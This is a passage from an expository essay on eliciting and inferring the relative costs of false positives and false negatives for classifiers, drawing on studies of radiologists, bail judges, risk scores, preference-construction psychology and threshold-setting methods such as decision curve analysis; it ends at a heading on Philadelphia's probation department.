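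Some pairs of radiologists can be ranked by skill without assuming anything about how they weigh false positives against false negatives. A radiologist who diagnoses more patients than a colleague and also misses more cases must be less skilled. The same is true of one who, per 100 patients, diagnoses one fewer but misses two more, because diagnosing one fewer patient can add at most one miss.

Chan and colleagues estimated the costs with a model in which each radiologist sees a noisy signal of how ill the patient is and diagnoses pneumonia when the signal exceeds a cut-off. The signal's correlation with the patient's real condition averages 0.85, and ranges from 0.76 at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 0.93 at the 90th. When misses are worse than false alarms, a less accurate radiologist should diagnose more patients, because fewer patients look clearly healthy when the signal is weak.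 Chan and colleagues account for this in the model and attribute the remaining differences in diagnosis rates to costs.

On average, decisions implied that a miss was 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis, which corresponds to a threshold of 13%. The ratio ranged from 5.6:1 at the 10th percentile to 7.9:1 at the 90th, a far narrower range than the 1.5:1 to 19:1 implied by clinicians' stated thresholds for ovarian surgery. Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in decisions and 78% of the variation in outcomes.

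The estimate assumes that each radiologist chooses the best cut-off for their own skill and values. This assumption fails if radiologists misjudge the probability of pneumonia or their own accuracy. If they all thought every risk was twice as high as it was, like the imaginary doctor, their real average ratio would be only 2.9:1. If they shifted their cut-offs too little, like the participants in the dots experiment, the real ratio would be higher than 6.7:1. We can't tell from X-ray data alone which of these happened.

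The figure of 6.7:1 is also less than half of either of the two ratios for pneumonia that Nixon and colleagues give. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because their 14.7:1 comes from a study of doctors deciding whether to order a chest X-ray, and a needless X-ray does less harm than needless antibiotics.

Radiologists may also adapt their cut-offs to where they work. *Deep learning for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis via chest radiography* (2021) reports that radiologists in India found a smaller share of tuberculosis cases than radiologists in the United States, but raised fewer false alarms. Prevalence alone would suggest the reverse, because the same shadow on an X-ray is more likely to be tuberculosis in India. The suggested explanation is that flagging too many people in India would overwhelm the capacity for further tests, while American radiologists aim to prevent outbreaks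 of a rare disease. If so, the cut-offs reflect the local consequences of a false alarm and don't measure how much radiologists fear missing tuberculosis. Even the nine radiologists in India varied, finding between 69% and 87% of cases.

### Judges whose decisions fit no ratio

When a judge decides whether to detain a defendant before trial, a false positive is detaining someone who would have come to court, and a false negative is releasing someone who then fails to appear. If the defendant is detained, no one can learn whether they would have appeared. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) proves that, without further assumptions, any pattern of decisions is consistent with a judge who predicts well. The judge might weigh the two errors differently for each type of defendant, or might have learned something in court that isn't in the records.

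Rambachan gets around this with two assumptions. The first is that some characteristics, such as a record of missing court dates, affect only how risky the judge thinks a defendant is, while others, such as race, may also affect how much the judge minds each error. The second concerns the missing outcomes. Judges in New York City get their cases almost at random, and some are more lenient than others, so the defendants whom lenient judges release give an idea of what those detained by strict judges would have done. This limits how high the failure rate among detained defendants could be.

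Suppose a judge releases some defendants, 40% of whom then fail to appear, and detains others of the same race, at most 30% of whom would have failed to appear. If the judge predicted risks accurately, releasing the first group would require a threshold of at least 40% and detaining the second would require one of at most 30%, so no cost ratio can justify both decisions. This holds even if the judge has private information, because each group's average risk would still have to fall on the correct side of the threshold.

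Rambachan looks for contradictions of this kind in decisions from 2008 to 2013 and estimates that at least 20% of the city's judges made systematic mistakes in predicting failure to appear. These judges' beliefs about risk differed too little between predictably safe and predictably risky defendants. For the other judges, some cost ratio could fit their decisions, but the test doesn't identify which one.

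He also simulated replacing the judges who made such mistakes with an algorithm. When the algorithm replaced them only for the defendants they misjudged, at the two extremes of risk, it did at least as well as the judges under any relative weighting of failures to appear and detentions. When it replaced them for every defendant, it could do better or worse, depending on the weighting. Society therefore still has to choose a cost ratio, which the judges' decisions can't supply.

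Costs are easier to infer from bail decisions than from most others. *Man and machine* (2026) notes that decisions to jail or release convicted people often involve considerations other than the risk of reoffending, whereas the law requires New York judges to base bail decisions on risk alone. To estimate each judge's costs, researchers have to assume more. *A Bayesian Model of Cash Bail Decisions* (2021) assumes that magistrates act rationally and set bail only to get defendants back to court. If a magistrate used bail as punishment, the model would overestimate how much that magistrate minds missed court dates.

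### Asking which costs would favour the judge

Another approach is to ask at which cost ratios a judge's decisions are preferable to those of a risk score, without estimating the judge's own costs. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) take this approach in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, using an experiment on 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge chose between requiring cash bail and releasing the person on a signed promise. In a random selection of cases, the judge saw the recommendation of a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment. A false positive was cash bail for someone who would have behaved well without it.

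Ben-Michael and colleagues compare the total cost of the judge's errors with that of the score's errors across the possible ratios. Nobody knows how people given cash bail would have behaved without it, so the researchers can calculate only upper and lower bounds on the difference. The ratios therefore fall into three groups: those at which the judge is better, those at which the score is better, and those at which the data can't show which is better.

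When the judge did not see the score, the judge demanded cash bail in 25% of cases, while the score recommended it in 36%, a net 11 more people per 100. If these additional people were no riskier than the average arrestee, the score would be preferable only to someone with a cost ratio above 4.6:1 for failing to appear, 3:1 for a new crime, or 19:1 for a new violent crime. (This is only an illustration, using the average rates in the data of 18%, 25% and 5%.) The researchers found that the score alone produced substantially more false positives than the judge. With both errors weighted equally, it also made significantly more mistakes overall about violent crime. Showing the judge the score did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong.

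Each of the three field studies gets around the identification problem by assuming something different, and learns something different about costs.

| Study | What it can learn about costs | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | A cost ratio for each radiologist | Radiologists see similar patients and choose the best cut-off for their own skill and values |
| Rambachan | Whether any ratio fits a judge's decisions | Some characteristics affect risk but not costs, and judges see similar defendants |
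| Ben-Michael and colleagues | The ratios at which the judge or the score is preferable | The score affects arrestees only through the judge, and the right decision depends only on how they would behave without cash bail |

The Dane County method requires no assumptions about the judge's beliefs, but it doesn't measure the judge's values. A judge could outperform the score when the two types of error are weighted 1:1, even if the judge privately weights them 10:1.

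### Errors that users have lived with

People can also judge a classifier after experiencing its mistakes, instead of choosing between tables of numbers. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023) summarises an experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues (2019) with a system that found meeting requests in emails and scheduled them. One version avoided false negatives, and the other avoided false positives. Users minded false negatives more, although other researchers had argued that users generally mind false positives more. They also thought the version that avoided false positives was less accurate.

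The users' preference may depend on this particular task. Deleting an unwanted meeting takes a moment, but users get no reminder of a meeting the system overlooked. Spam filter users might well prefer the opposite, because a false positive can hide an important message. The result is good evidence of which error users of the meeting system disliked more, but it doesn't show how many unwanted meetings they would accept to avoid one missed meeting.

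Users can react only to errors they notice. Papenmeier and colleagues gave 225 people 30 sentences from descriptions of jackets or laptops, each with a label that supposedly came from a classifier. Participants said whether they agreed with each label and then estimated how many labels were right. Three of the five fictitious classifiers made eight mistakes each, for an accuracy of 73%. Participants estimated an accuracy of 66% for the one that made its mistakes on easy sentences, 73% for the one that made them on difficult sentences, and 78% for the one that made them on sentences that could equally well describe either product.

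The mistakes on ambiguous sentences did less damage because people often didn't see them as mistakes. Participants accepted 67% of the labels on the ten ambiguous sentences, although only two were correct. They accepted 21% on the easy sentences, which had the same number of correct labels. Several said they accepted the classifier's label when in doubt.

Each classifier made half its mistakes on jackets and half on laptops, so the experiment can't show which error people minded more. But it suggests a problem for anyone who uses users' satisfaction to infer how much they mind each error. In medicine, further tests usually reveal a false alarm, whereas a miss may surface years later or never. Someone who considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm, but notices every false alarm and only one miss in five, will react as if a miss were only twice as bad.

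### When to trust the statement and when the decision

Suppose the doctor who doubles every risk correctly states her cost ratio as 4:1, but her decisions imply 9:1. The simplest way for a hospital to find out which ratio to use is to show her accurate risks. If she then stops treating patients whose risk is between 10% and 20%, her stated ratio was right and her earlier decisions rested on a false belief about risk. Tuning a classifier to those decisions would be a serious mistake, because it would flag patients she would not treat if she knew their risk.

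If she understands and trusts the accurate risks but keeps treating the same patients, her stated trade-off is probably inaccurate. People's statements may also be inaccurate when their decisions are steady but don't follow from what they say, as with the English GPs, although settled beliefs about risk could explain why those decisions are steady.

Decisions can also be mistaken when nobody has stated a cost ratio. If Rambachan's assumptions hold, the New York judges who released riskier defendants and detained safer ones made mistakes whatever their cost ratio. Laboratory participants who shift their cut-off too little earn fewer points than they could, although this is a mistake only if points are all they care about.

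Sometimes the statement and the decision are both accurate because they concern different harms. A doctor may say 4:1 when she thinks only of her patients' health, but treat at a risk she correctly estimates to be 10% because a missed case could also lead to a lawsuit. The ratio she states and the one her decision implies are then both accurate, and the hospital has to decide whether its classifier should protect doctors from lawsuits.

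## Why different questions produce different ratios

A doctor's decisions may be inconsistent with what she says because the two concern different harms, but people also contradict themselves when every question concerns the same harms. Psychologists have studied these contradictions since the 1960s, mostly with gambles, illnesses and public policies. None of the experiments below used a classifier, so applying their results to false positives and false negatives is an extrapolation.

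### Looking up a ratio or working one out

In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1995) quotes three views of what happens when people report a value. They may know the value directly, as they know the multiplication table. They may have a value as they have a body temperature, and report it as well as they can, possibly with bias. Or they may construct it when asked. Slovic favours the third view.

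Metric elicitation assumes that people already hold the value being elicited. In *Knowing What You Want*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein call it an article of faith among many researchers that people hold reasonably well-defined opinions and that careful questioning can bring them out. Fischhoff questioned this in the title of another paper, *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, he argues that people can't know what they want in every possible situation, so they have to work out specific preferences from more basic values.

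People seem to have to work out a cost ratio when asked for one. A doctor can be sure that a missed cancer is far worse than a needless biopsy without ever having decided whether it is 10 or 40 times as bad. In *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation*, Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2012) give the everyday example that people easily say they prefer more holiday to less, but not that they like 30 days 2.5 times as much as 28.

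Some of what people report is stable, which supports the view that they already have a value for the trade-off. All ten subjects in the first test of metric elicitation considered a miss worse than a false alarm, and GPs who referred readily for one cancer tended to do so for another. Disagreement between methods doesn't refute this view, since the methods could be measuring the same value inaccurately. But they should still rank people in roughly the same order. Dhami's three measures of reasonable doubt did not do this for jurors, and the GPs' two answers about errors did so only weakly. Random error also weakens correlations, so these results don't settle whether people have an existing value.

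Part of the dispute is over what "constructed" means. According to *Values and preferences defining preference construction*, it can mean that a preference changes with the context, or only that people calculate it when they need it. Few people remember what 17 times 24 is, but everyone who works it out correctly gets 408. A constructed cost ratio could be just as reliable if people always started from the same values and combined them in the same way. The experiments suggest that different questions lead people to combine those values differently.

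### Choosing and matching

*Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) compared two ways of asking about a trade-off. In a choice task, people pick one of two options. In a matching task, they fill in a missing number to make the two options equally good. Someone who applies the same trade-off in both tasks should give compatible answers.

In one of their problems, people chose between two road safety programmes. Programme X saved more lives than programme Y, but at a higher cost per life saved. Slovic reports that 67% chose X. Other groups saw the same problem with one number missing and filled it in to make the two programmes equally attractive. For some, the missing number was the cost of X, which was $55 million in the full version. The researchers inferred that anyone who filled in less than that would choose Y at the full price. The matching answers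 implied that only 4% of people favoured X.

Tversky and colleagues called this the prominence effect, meaning that the more important feature of the options counts for more in choice than in matching. They suggest that choosing encourages people to take whichever option is better on the most important feature, because this is easier than weighing everything and easier to justify, while matching makes them think about quantities because they have to fill in a number. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* proposes more broadly that the important feature gets more weight whenever the task is to tell options apart rather than make them equal. In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, answers on rating scales fell between those from choice and matching.

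The effect also appears when the same people do both tasks. Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022), in *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, described two cancer treatments to 1,217 Swedish adults. One cost a million kronor per patient and killed 1% of patients immediately. The other killed nobody, and participants filled in the cost that would make it equally attractive. Later in the survey, they chose between the two treatments, with their own figure filled in. Although they had called the two equally attractive, 90% chose the safer one, and 94% did so in a second scenario where the risk was paralysis. Among international specialists in health-care priority setting, the figures were 81% and 86%.

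These percentages cover only people whose first answer made sense. Persson and colleagues excluded anyone who had not given the safer treatment a higher cost, which removed 46% of the Swedish sample from the cancer scenario. The percentages also don't show how large the effect is. Someone who considers two treatments equal still has to choose one, and if everybody broke the tie by choosing the safer one, the figure would be 100% even though nobody valued safety more than before. Tie-breaking can't explain the road safety result, because most of the matching answers implied that X was too expensive.

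### Two ratios from one doctor

Suppose a doctor is comparing two classifiers for 1,000 patients. The first misses ten sick patients and raises 95 false alarms. The second misses five, and she has to say how many false alarms would make it exactly as good as the first. If she answers 145, she is accepting 50 more false alarms to avoid five misses, so her matched cost ratio is 10:1.

A week later she sees the two completed classifiers side by side and picks the one with fewer misses. This choice shows only that her ratio is now above 10:1. To find out how far above, an interviewer adds false alarms to that classifier until she no longer prefers it, which happens at 195.

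| | Misses | False alarms | Cost ratio | Decision threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 10 | 95 | – | – |
| Second classifier, when she fills in the number | 5 | 145 | 10:1 | 9.1% |
| Second classifier, when she chooses | 5 | 195 | 20:1 | 4.8% |

Metric elicitation uses only choices, so it would produce a ratio near 20:1. If most medical users care more about misses than false positives, it may overstate how much worse they consider a miss. For a juror who cares most about false convictions, the same effect would exaggerate their harm. This effect might also be one reason most Americans called false convictions worse when interviewers made them choose, but called the two errors equally bad when that was an option.

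Researchers disagree about whether the doctor's 10:1 or her 20:1 is closer to what she values. Persson and colleagues consider the prominence effect a bias, because people who pick the safer treatment ignore what else the money could do for patients. By the same reasoning, when the doctor chooses, she neglects the 100 extra people who receive a false alarm.

But matching distorts answers too. A Swedish participant who wrote 1.1 million kronor was valuing a life at 10 million, since the safer treatment prevents one death per 100 patients. Someone who had not done that sum might well find the figure they wrote too low when shown the choice. Slovic also describes evidence that people give a feature more weight when they have to answer in its units. A doctor who fills in a number of false alarms may therefore give false alarms too much weight, which lowers her ratio.

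Researchers could test this by leaving the other number blank. If the second classifier raises 145 false alarms, the doctor should say, to stay at 10:1, that it would have to miss five patients to be as good as the first. If she says seven, she is accepting 50 extra false alarms to avoid three misses, and her matched ratio has risen to about 17:1. In that case, much of the gap between 10:1 and 20:1 would come from the units of the answer, and there would be no particular reason to treat either number as her real ratio.

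### Scales with two ends

Rating scales tend to shrink large ratios. Baron, Wu and colleagues (2001), in *Analog scale, magnitude estimation, and person trade-off as measures of health utility*, describe a survey about a harmless cyst on the hand that hurts mildly about once a month. The ratings put the cyst at 8 on a scale from 0 (normal health) to 100 (death), making it about a twelfth as bad as death.

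Baron and colleagues then compared two kinds of question with 20 people, mostly students. When people were asked how many times as bad one condition was as another, their answers on average made blindness 17% as bad as being both blind and deaf, so the combination was nearly six times as bad. On a scale from 0 (no impairment) to 100 (blind and deaf), 19 of the same 20 people rated blindness 50 or higher, which makes the combination at most twice as bad.

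The researchers consider the scale answers wrong. They report that 19 people also said it was worse for a blind person to become blind and deaf than for a healthy person to become blind, which would put blindness below 50. The sample question in the paper instead has both people becoming deaf, and an answer to that would not rule out a score above 50. The researchers suggest that people judge each condition by its distance from normal health, and that differences between conditions seem smaller the further they are from normal health.

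If people rate classifier errors in the same way, a needless biopsy will get 10 or 20 points out of 100 when it should get one or two, and a ratio of 100:1 or 50:1 will come out as 10:1 or 5:1. Direct ratings should therefore give lower ratios than other methods whenever one error is far worse than the other, as they did for the tuberculosis doctors.

### Numbers in the question

People asked for a number often start from one they can see and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Slovic describes an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran at a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers chose between pairs of bets and also named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In one pair, both bets were worth nine chips on average. The first gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24, while the second gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 and a 10/12 chance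 of losing five.

Gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but 88% put a higher price on the one with the big prize. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the big-prize bet higher. Slovic and Lichtenstein proposed that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough for the small chance of winning. Later work found that the prizes also influenced the prices people set because both were amounts of money. When the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, the rate of these reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

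In a question about classifiers, people might start from the number of false alarms on the screen. The doctor who filled in 145 may have started at the first classifier's 95 and stopped too soon. If she had started from a classifier with 400 false alarms and worked down, she might have stopped at 250, a ratio of 31:1. An example in the instructions, such as the "10x worse for me" that interviewers offered after the first test of metric elicitation, could have a similar effect.

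People can also anchor when they choose between classifiers, because every pair displays numbers. Anchoring may be one reason the screening experiments that offered higher ratios tended to produce higher estimates.

### Large quantities

People's answers also tend to grow more slowly than the quantities they describe. Baron and colleagues found this by checking whether people's ratios were consistent when multiplied. On average, participants judged blindness in one eye 13.8% as bad as blindness in both, and blindness in both eyes 17.4% as bad as being blind and deaf. Multiplying these figures implies that blindness in one eye is 2.4% as bad as being blind and deaf, a ratio of about 42:1. When participants compared those two conditions directly, the figure was 10.6%, or about 9:1. Their answers were inconsistent in the same way when they were asked how many people with one condition doctors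 would have to cure to do as much good as curing ten with another.

The test doesn't show which answer is wrong. *Types of inconsistency in health-state utility judgments* (Baron and Ubel, 2002) points out that people may respond too little to large differences, too much to small ones, or both.

A doctor might say that a missed cancer is ten times as bad as a needless operation, and that a needless operation is ten times as bad as a needless scan. Multiplying these ratios makes a missed cancer 100 times as bad as a needless scan, but she might say 30 if asked to compare the two directly. The threshold for ordering a scan would be a 1% chance of cancer with a ratio of 100, and 3.2% with a ratio of 30.

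Insensitivity to quantity should also make the ratio depend on how many patients a question mentions. Someone who accepts 40 false alarms to avoid one miss might accept only 200 to avoid ten, which would lower her ratio from 40:1 to 20:1. She may have concluded that false alarms do more harm as they accumulate, or she may equally be treating 200 and 400 as much the same large number.

### Refusing to trade

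Some people say that no benefit could justify a certain harm. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, study such refusals, which they call protected values. Taken literally, a protected value is infinite, so only a classifier that misses nobody would satisfy a person who would accept any number of false alarms to avoid one missed cancer. In practice, that usually means flagging everyone. Some of the patients and women who accepted every number of false alarms in the screening studies may have thought this way.

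Baron and Leshner asked 50 students about 13 actions, such as cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest. In 57% of their answers, the students said the action was never acceptable, however great the benefits. The interviewer then invited them to think of benefits that would make the actions they had ruled out acceptable. They thought of some for about half of these actions, but took back only around 10% of their "never acceptable" answers.

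The researchers conclude that people back down from protected values when challenged, although in this experiment they held on to most of them. In later experiments, which support the conclusion better, people said the amount of harm made no difference to their protected values, but they were less absolute when the harm was smaller or less likely. *What's bad is easy* found that people disapprove of taboo trade-offs consistently across several methods of asking, and that their answers are better understood as attitudes than as valuations, even when they answer in money. A woman who says she would accept 10,000 false alarms per life saved may similarly be expressing how strongly she feels about cancer.

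The wording of a classifier's error rate could affect whether people are willing to trade one kind of error for the other at all. People may refuse a trade described as "one more patient whose cancer goes undetected." Some of them might accept it if it were described as a rise in each patient's chance of a missed cancer from two in 1,000 to three in 1,000, although the two descriptions mean the same thing among 1,000 patients.

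### Whether the disagreement is reasonable

Some of these differences make sense because the questions aren't equivalent. A rating measures how bad something is for one person, while a question about numbers of people is about how to treat two groups. Ubel, Loewenstein and colleagues (1996), in *Individual utilities are inconsistent with rationing choices*, asked economics students to value several states of health, then used each student's answers to write choices between treating different groups of patients. Based on those answers, the students should have been indifferent between the groups, but they rejected these trade-offs. Their choices valued treating severely ill people between ten and 100,000 times as much as their earlier answers had predicted.

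Fairness may explain part of this gap. Baron and Ubel asked 114 people to compare health conditions, either directly or by the number of people to protect from each. People called two conditions equal more often when asked about numbers of people, perhaps because any other answer seemed to put one group of patients above another. A doctor who believes every patient has the same right to a correct decision might likewise say one miss equals one false alarm, even though she knows the miss does more harm.

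Fairness can't explain all of the inconsistency. The students' choices in the rationing study also contradicted one another, since the same treatment seemed ten times as beneficial in one scenario and 100 times as beneficial in others. In Baron and colleagues' experiment, ratios failed to multiply even when people only said how many times as bad one condition was as another, without choosing between patients.

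Another defence is that people learn what they think by answering, so contradictory first answers are a normal stage in forming a view. *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions* describes two forums on energy policy in West Germany, where the values that participants gave in a formal exercise conflicted substantially with their intuitive judgements. The participants were eager to resolve the conflicts and did so. Baron and colleagues found that training people to notice inconsistencies improved the agreement between methods, and that the improvement carried over from one method to another. In the gambling experiments, economists eventually eliminated the reversals with markets that had repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

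Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993) conclude in *Valuing Environmental Resources* that survey designers should think of themselves as architects who help build a defensible value, not as archaeologists who uncover one. But designers may then influence the value with their own preferences. The doctor with ratios of 10:1 and 20:1 can become consistent by changing either number, and she may change whichever one the interviewer seems to doubt.

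An experiment could test how much the starting question affects the ratios doctors report. Researchers would randomly assign doctors to begin with either matching or choice, show all of them where their answers conflict, and let them revise until the conflicts disappear. If the two groups ended with similar ratios, the starting question would matter little. If the matching group stayed near 10:1 and the choice group near 20:1, the ratios would depend on which question came first, even though each doctor's final answers were consistent.

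## Eliciting costs from experts for a working classifier

A hospital has to set its classifier's threshold even if its doctors answer 10:1 to one question and 20:1 to another. How much the difference matters depends on how much extra harm the wrong ratio would do, which the hospital can work out from the classifier's scores.

### What a wrong ratio costs

As in metric elicitation, scale the two costs to add up to 1, so that a false positive costs $c$, a false negative costs $1-c$ and the best threshold is $c$. Suppose that the scores are calibrated, meaning that of the patients given a 20% risk, 20% are ill, and that patients' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a threshold of $s$, a share $(1-s)^2/2$ of all patients are false positives and a share $s^2/2$ are false negatives, so the average loss per patient is

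$$\frac{c(1-s)^2}{2} + \frac{(1-c)s^2}{2} \;=\; \frac{c(1-c)}{2} + \frac{(s-c)^2}{2}.$$

The term $c(1-c)/2$ is the smallest loss anyone could achieve with these scores, and $(s-c)^2/2$ is the price of using the wrong threshold.

The South Asian tuberculosis doctors gave median ratios of 3:1, 16:1, 33:1 and 48:1, depending on the method. The table shows how much using each of the other ratios would increase the loss above its minimum if 16:1 is right. The last column repeats the calculation for patients whose risks follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19, so the average risk is only 5% and most patients are below it.

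| Ratio used | Threshold | Extra loss, risks spread evenly | Extra loss, mostly low risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1 | 25% | 66% | 43% |
| 16:1 | 5.9% | 0 | 0 |
| 33:1 | 2.9% | 1.6% | 13% |
| 48:1 | 2.0% | 2.7% | 24% |
| Flag everyone | 0% | 6% | 74% |

When risks are spread evenly, doubling the ratio does almost no harm, while cutting it to 3:1 does a lot. A wrong ratio changes the decision only for patients whose risk lies between the two thresholds, and each of them adds a loss equal to the distance between their risk and $c$. Doubling the ratio affects patients with a risk between 2.9% and 5.9%. Only 29 in 1,000 patients fall in that range when risks are spread evenly, but about 250 in 1,000 do in the low-risk group, so overstating the ratio does more harm there.

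If a test gives no patient a score between 2% and 25%, all four ratios lead to the same decisions. A hospital can therefore plot its patients' scores first to see which differences between ratios are worth asking an expert about.

### Asking for a threshold or a number of false alarms

The shortest protocol asks for the threshold itself, or for the number of patients a doctor would treat to find one case. A careful version has four steps:

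1. The interviewer names the action, such as a biopsy, and describes what happens to a patient after each error.
2. The doctor imagines patients who all have the same risk, and gives the largest number that it would be worth treating to find one case.
3. If the answer is $N$, the interviewer records a threshold of $1/N$ and a cost ratio of $(N-1)$:1.
4. The interviewer reads back what this means for a patient just above the threshold and one just below it, and the doctor can change the answer.

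The evidence from users is discouraging, although the researchers who collected it left out some of these steps. The number of false alarms the English GPs said was acceptable did not significantly predict their referrals, and the Rwandan health professionals named a threshold far above the one their own estimates implied.

A question about the threshold also has to make clear what the probability is a probability of. Djulbegovic and colleagues, in their revision of the threshold model, distinguish the chance that a patient has a disease from the chance that the patient will suffer the event that treatment is meant to prevent. Let $H$ be the chance that treatment causes serious harm, $RRR$ the proportion of events it prevents, $M$ the chance of an event in an untreated patient with the disease, and $V$ how bad the decision-maker considers the harm relative to the event. The two thresholds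 are

$$P_t = \frac{V H}{RRR \cdot M}, \qquad M_t = \frac{V H}{RRR}.$$

Suppose a blood thinner causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of dangerous clots, and that 25% of patients with the disease would have such a clot if untreated. Someone who considers a bleed as bad as a clot should treat when the chance of disease is above 10%, which is equivalent to a chance of a clot above 2.5%. Two doctors with the same values could therefore answer 10% and 2.5% if the question doesn't specify which chance it means.

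The formula also reduces what people have to report. A patient who considers a bleed half as bad as a clot reports only that judgement ($V$ = 0.5), which halves both thresholds. The other values come from trial data. As with the tuberculosis calculations, the result doesn't account for any harm that nobody put into the formula.

### Rating regret on two scales

Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010), in *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, ask the doctor for two ratings instead. The doctor rates how much they would regret failing to give necessary treatment, then how much they would regret giving unnecessary treatment, each on a scale from 0 (no regret) to 100 (the most regret they could feel). Dividing the first rating by the second gives the cost ratio. A doctor who answers 60 and 30 has a ratio of 2:1 and a threshold of 33%.

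They define regret as the difference between the outcome of the action taken and the outcome of the action that would have been right, which is the difference the threshold formula requires. They also argue that an overall feeling of regret can cover many harms at once, and that more elaborate ways of measuring preferences take longer and can give biased answers.

Tsalatsanis and colleagues demonstrate the method with invented answers. One doctor rates the errors 50 and 10, which gives a threshold of about 17%, and another rates them 70 and 60, which gives a threshold of 46%. Evidence from real doctors is mixed. Regret ratings matched doctors' decisions in the embolism and leukaemia vignettes slightly better than published benefits and harms did, but the tuberculosis doctors' low ratio of 3:1 also came from regret ratings.

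The scales are least precise where many medical thresholds lie. Ratings of 98 and 2 give a ratio of 49:1, but a three-point slip, to 98 and 5, cuts it to about 20:1. Software that uses the method also needs to be checked for the case where a doctor gives needless treatment a rating of 0. Tsalatsanis and colleagues write that the threshold is then 100%, but their formula approaches 0% as the rating approaches 0, which makes sense because a doctor who sees no harm in needless treatment should treat everyone.

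### Asking for a range

An expert who can't choose between 5:1 and 15:1 may still be confident that the ratio is neither 1:1 nor 100:1. That can be enough to choose between two classifiers. In the hospital example at the start, classifier B is better than classifier A at every ratio below 19:1, so an expert whose range is 5:1 to 15:1 should choose B and doesn't need to narrow the range. With two fixed confusion matrices, the difference in total cost changes linearly with the ratio, so a classifier that is better at both ends of the range is also better everywhere between them.

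Most risk models let the user choose the threshold, and the confusion matrix then changes with the ratio. Decision curve analysis handles this by calculating each model's net benefit at every threshold $t$ in the range:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

Here $TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of true and false positives among $n$ patients. The fraction $t/(1-t)$ is one divided by the cost ratio, so the formula converts false positives into the number of true positives that would cancel them out. Tsalatsanis and colleagues derive the same formula from regret.

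Suppose 100 of 1,000 men have prostate cancer, and a urologist would never want a biopsy threshold below 5% or above 20%. A hospital is comparing its old risk model with a new one. The counts below are invented.

| Threshold | Cost ratio | New model: cancers found, false alarms | New model: net benefit per 1,000 | Old model: cancers found, false alarms | Old model: net benefit per 1,000 | Biopsy everyone: net benefit per 1,000 |
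|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19:1 | 92, 408 | 70.5 | 90, 510 | 63.2 | 52.6 |
| 10% | 9:1 | 80, 240 | 53.3 | 72, 258 | 43.3 | 0 |
| 20% | 4:1 | 60, 110 | 32.5 | 45, 105 | 18.8 | −125 |

At a 10% threshold, the new model finds eight more cancers per 1,000 men and raises 18 fewer false alarms. Nine false alarms count as much as one cancer found at that threshold, so the new model's advantage is worth ten extra cancers found. It also does better at 5% and at 20%. If a full plot shows that the curves don't cross between those two thresholds, the hospital should adopt the new model without asking the urologist for an exact ratio.

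Tsalatsanis and colleagues give a real example, also about prostate biopsies. Their statistical model did better than biopsying everyone or no one at thresholds from about 8% to 42%. After discussions with clinicians, they considered 10% to 40% a reasonable range, so they could recommend the model to almost any doctor.

After choosing the model, the hospital still has to decide which men to biopsy. If it sets the new model's threshold at 10% and the right ratio turns out to be 19:1, the total cost is 11% higher than at a 5% threshold. If the right ratio is 4:1, the total cost is 19% higher than at a 20% threshold. If the hospital sets the threshold for one end of the range and the right ratio is at the other, the total cost is 55% or 63% higher, depending on which end it chose, so an undecided hospital has a good reason to start near the middle.

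### When the curves cross

If one model is better at a threshold of 5% and the other at 20%, a decision curve shows this but doesn't settle which model to use. Flores and colleagues propose averaging the loss over the expert's range of thresholds. Their method builds on the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). This score is proportional to the average loss over every threshold from 0 to 1. Critics had objected that this range includes thresholds no doctor would use. Half of the thresholds, those above 0.5, imply that a false alarm is worse than a miss.

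For a threshold range of 5% to 20%, the repair is to count every prediction below 5% as 5% and every prediction above 20% as 20%, then calculate the squared errors as before. Predictions of 1% and 4% lead to the same decision at every threshold in the range, so the score should not distinguish them.

An average still depends on a judgement about costs. Weighting thresholds from 5% to 20% evenly puts half the weight on cost ratios below 7:1, while weighting the corresponding ratios, from 4:1 to 19:1, evenly puts half on ratios above 11.5:1. If the two averages favour different models, the expert has to say which part of the range is more plausible.

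In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) also account for uncertainty about how common the disease will be where doctors use the model. Prevalence can matter more than the cost ratio. In the breast cancer dataset from the first test of metric elicitation, 35% of samples were malignant. Suppose a clinic uses a model built on such data, but only 5% of its patients have cancer, and cancers look the same in the dataset and the clinic. A score of 9.1% then corresponds to a real risk of about 1%. If the clinic's doctors say a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, and the clinic applies the matching 9.1% threshold to the uncorrected scores, it will act as if a miss were 102 times as bad.

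Both papers take the experts' ranges as given, without examining whether those ranges usually contain the ratio the experts would choose after more thought. A range that is too narrow could make a disputed choice look settled.

### Philadelphia's probation department

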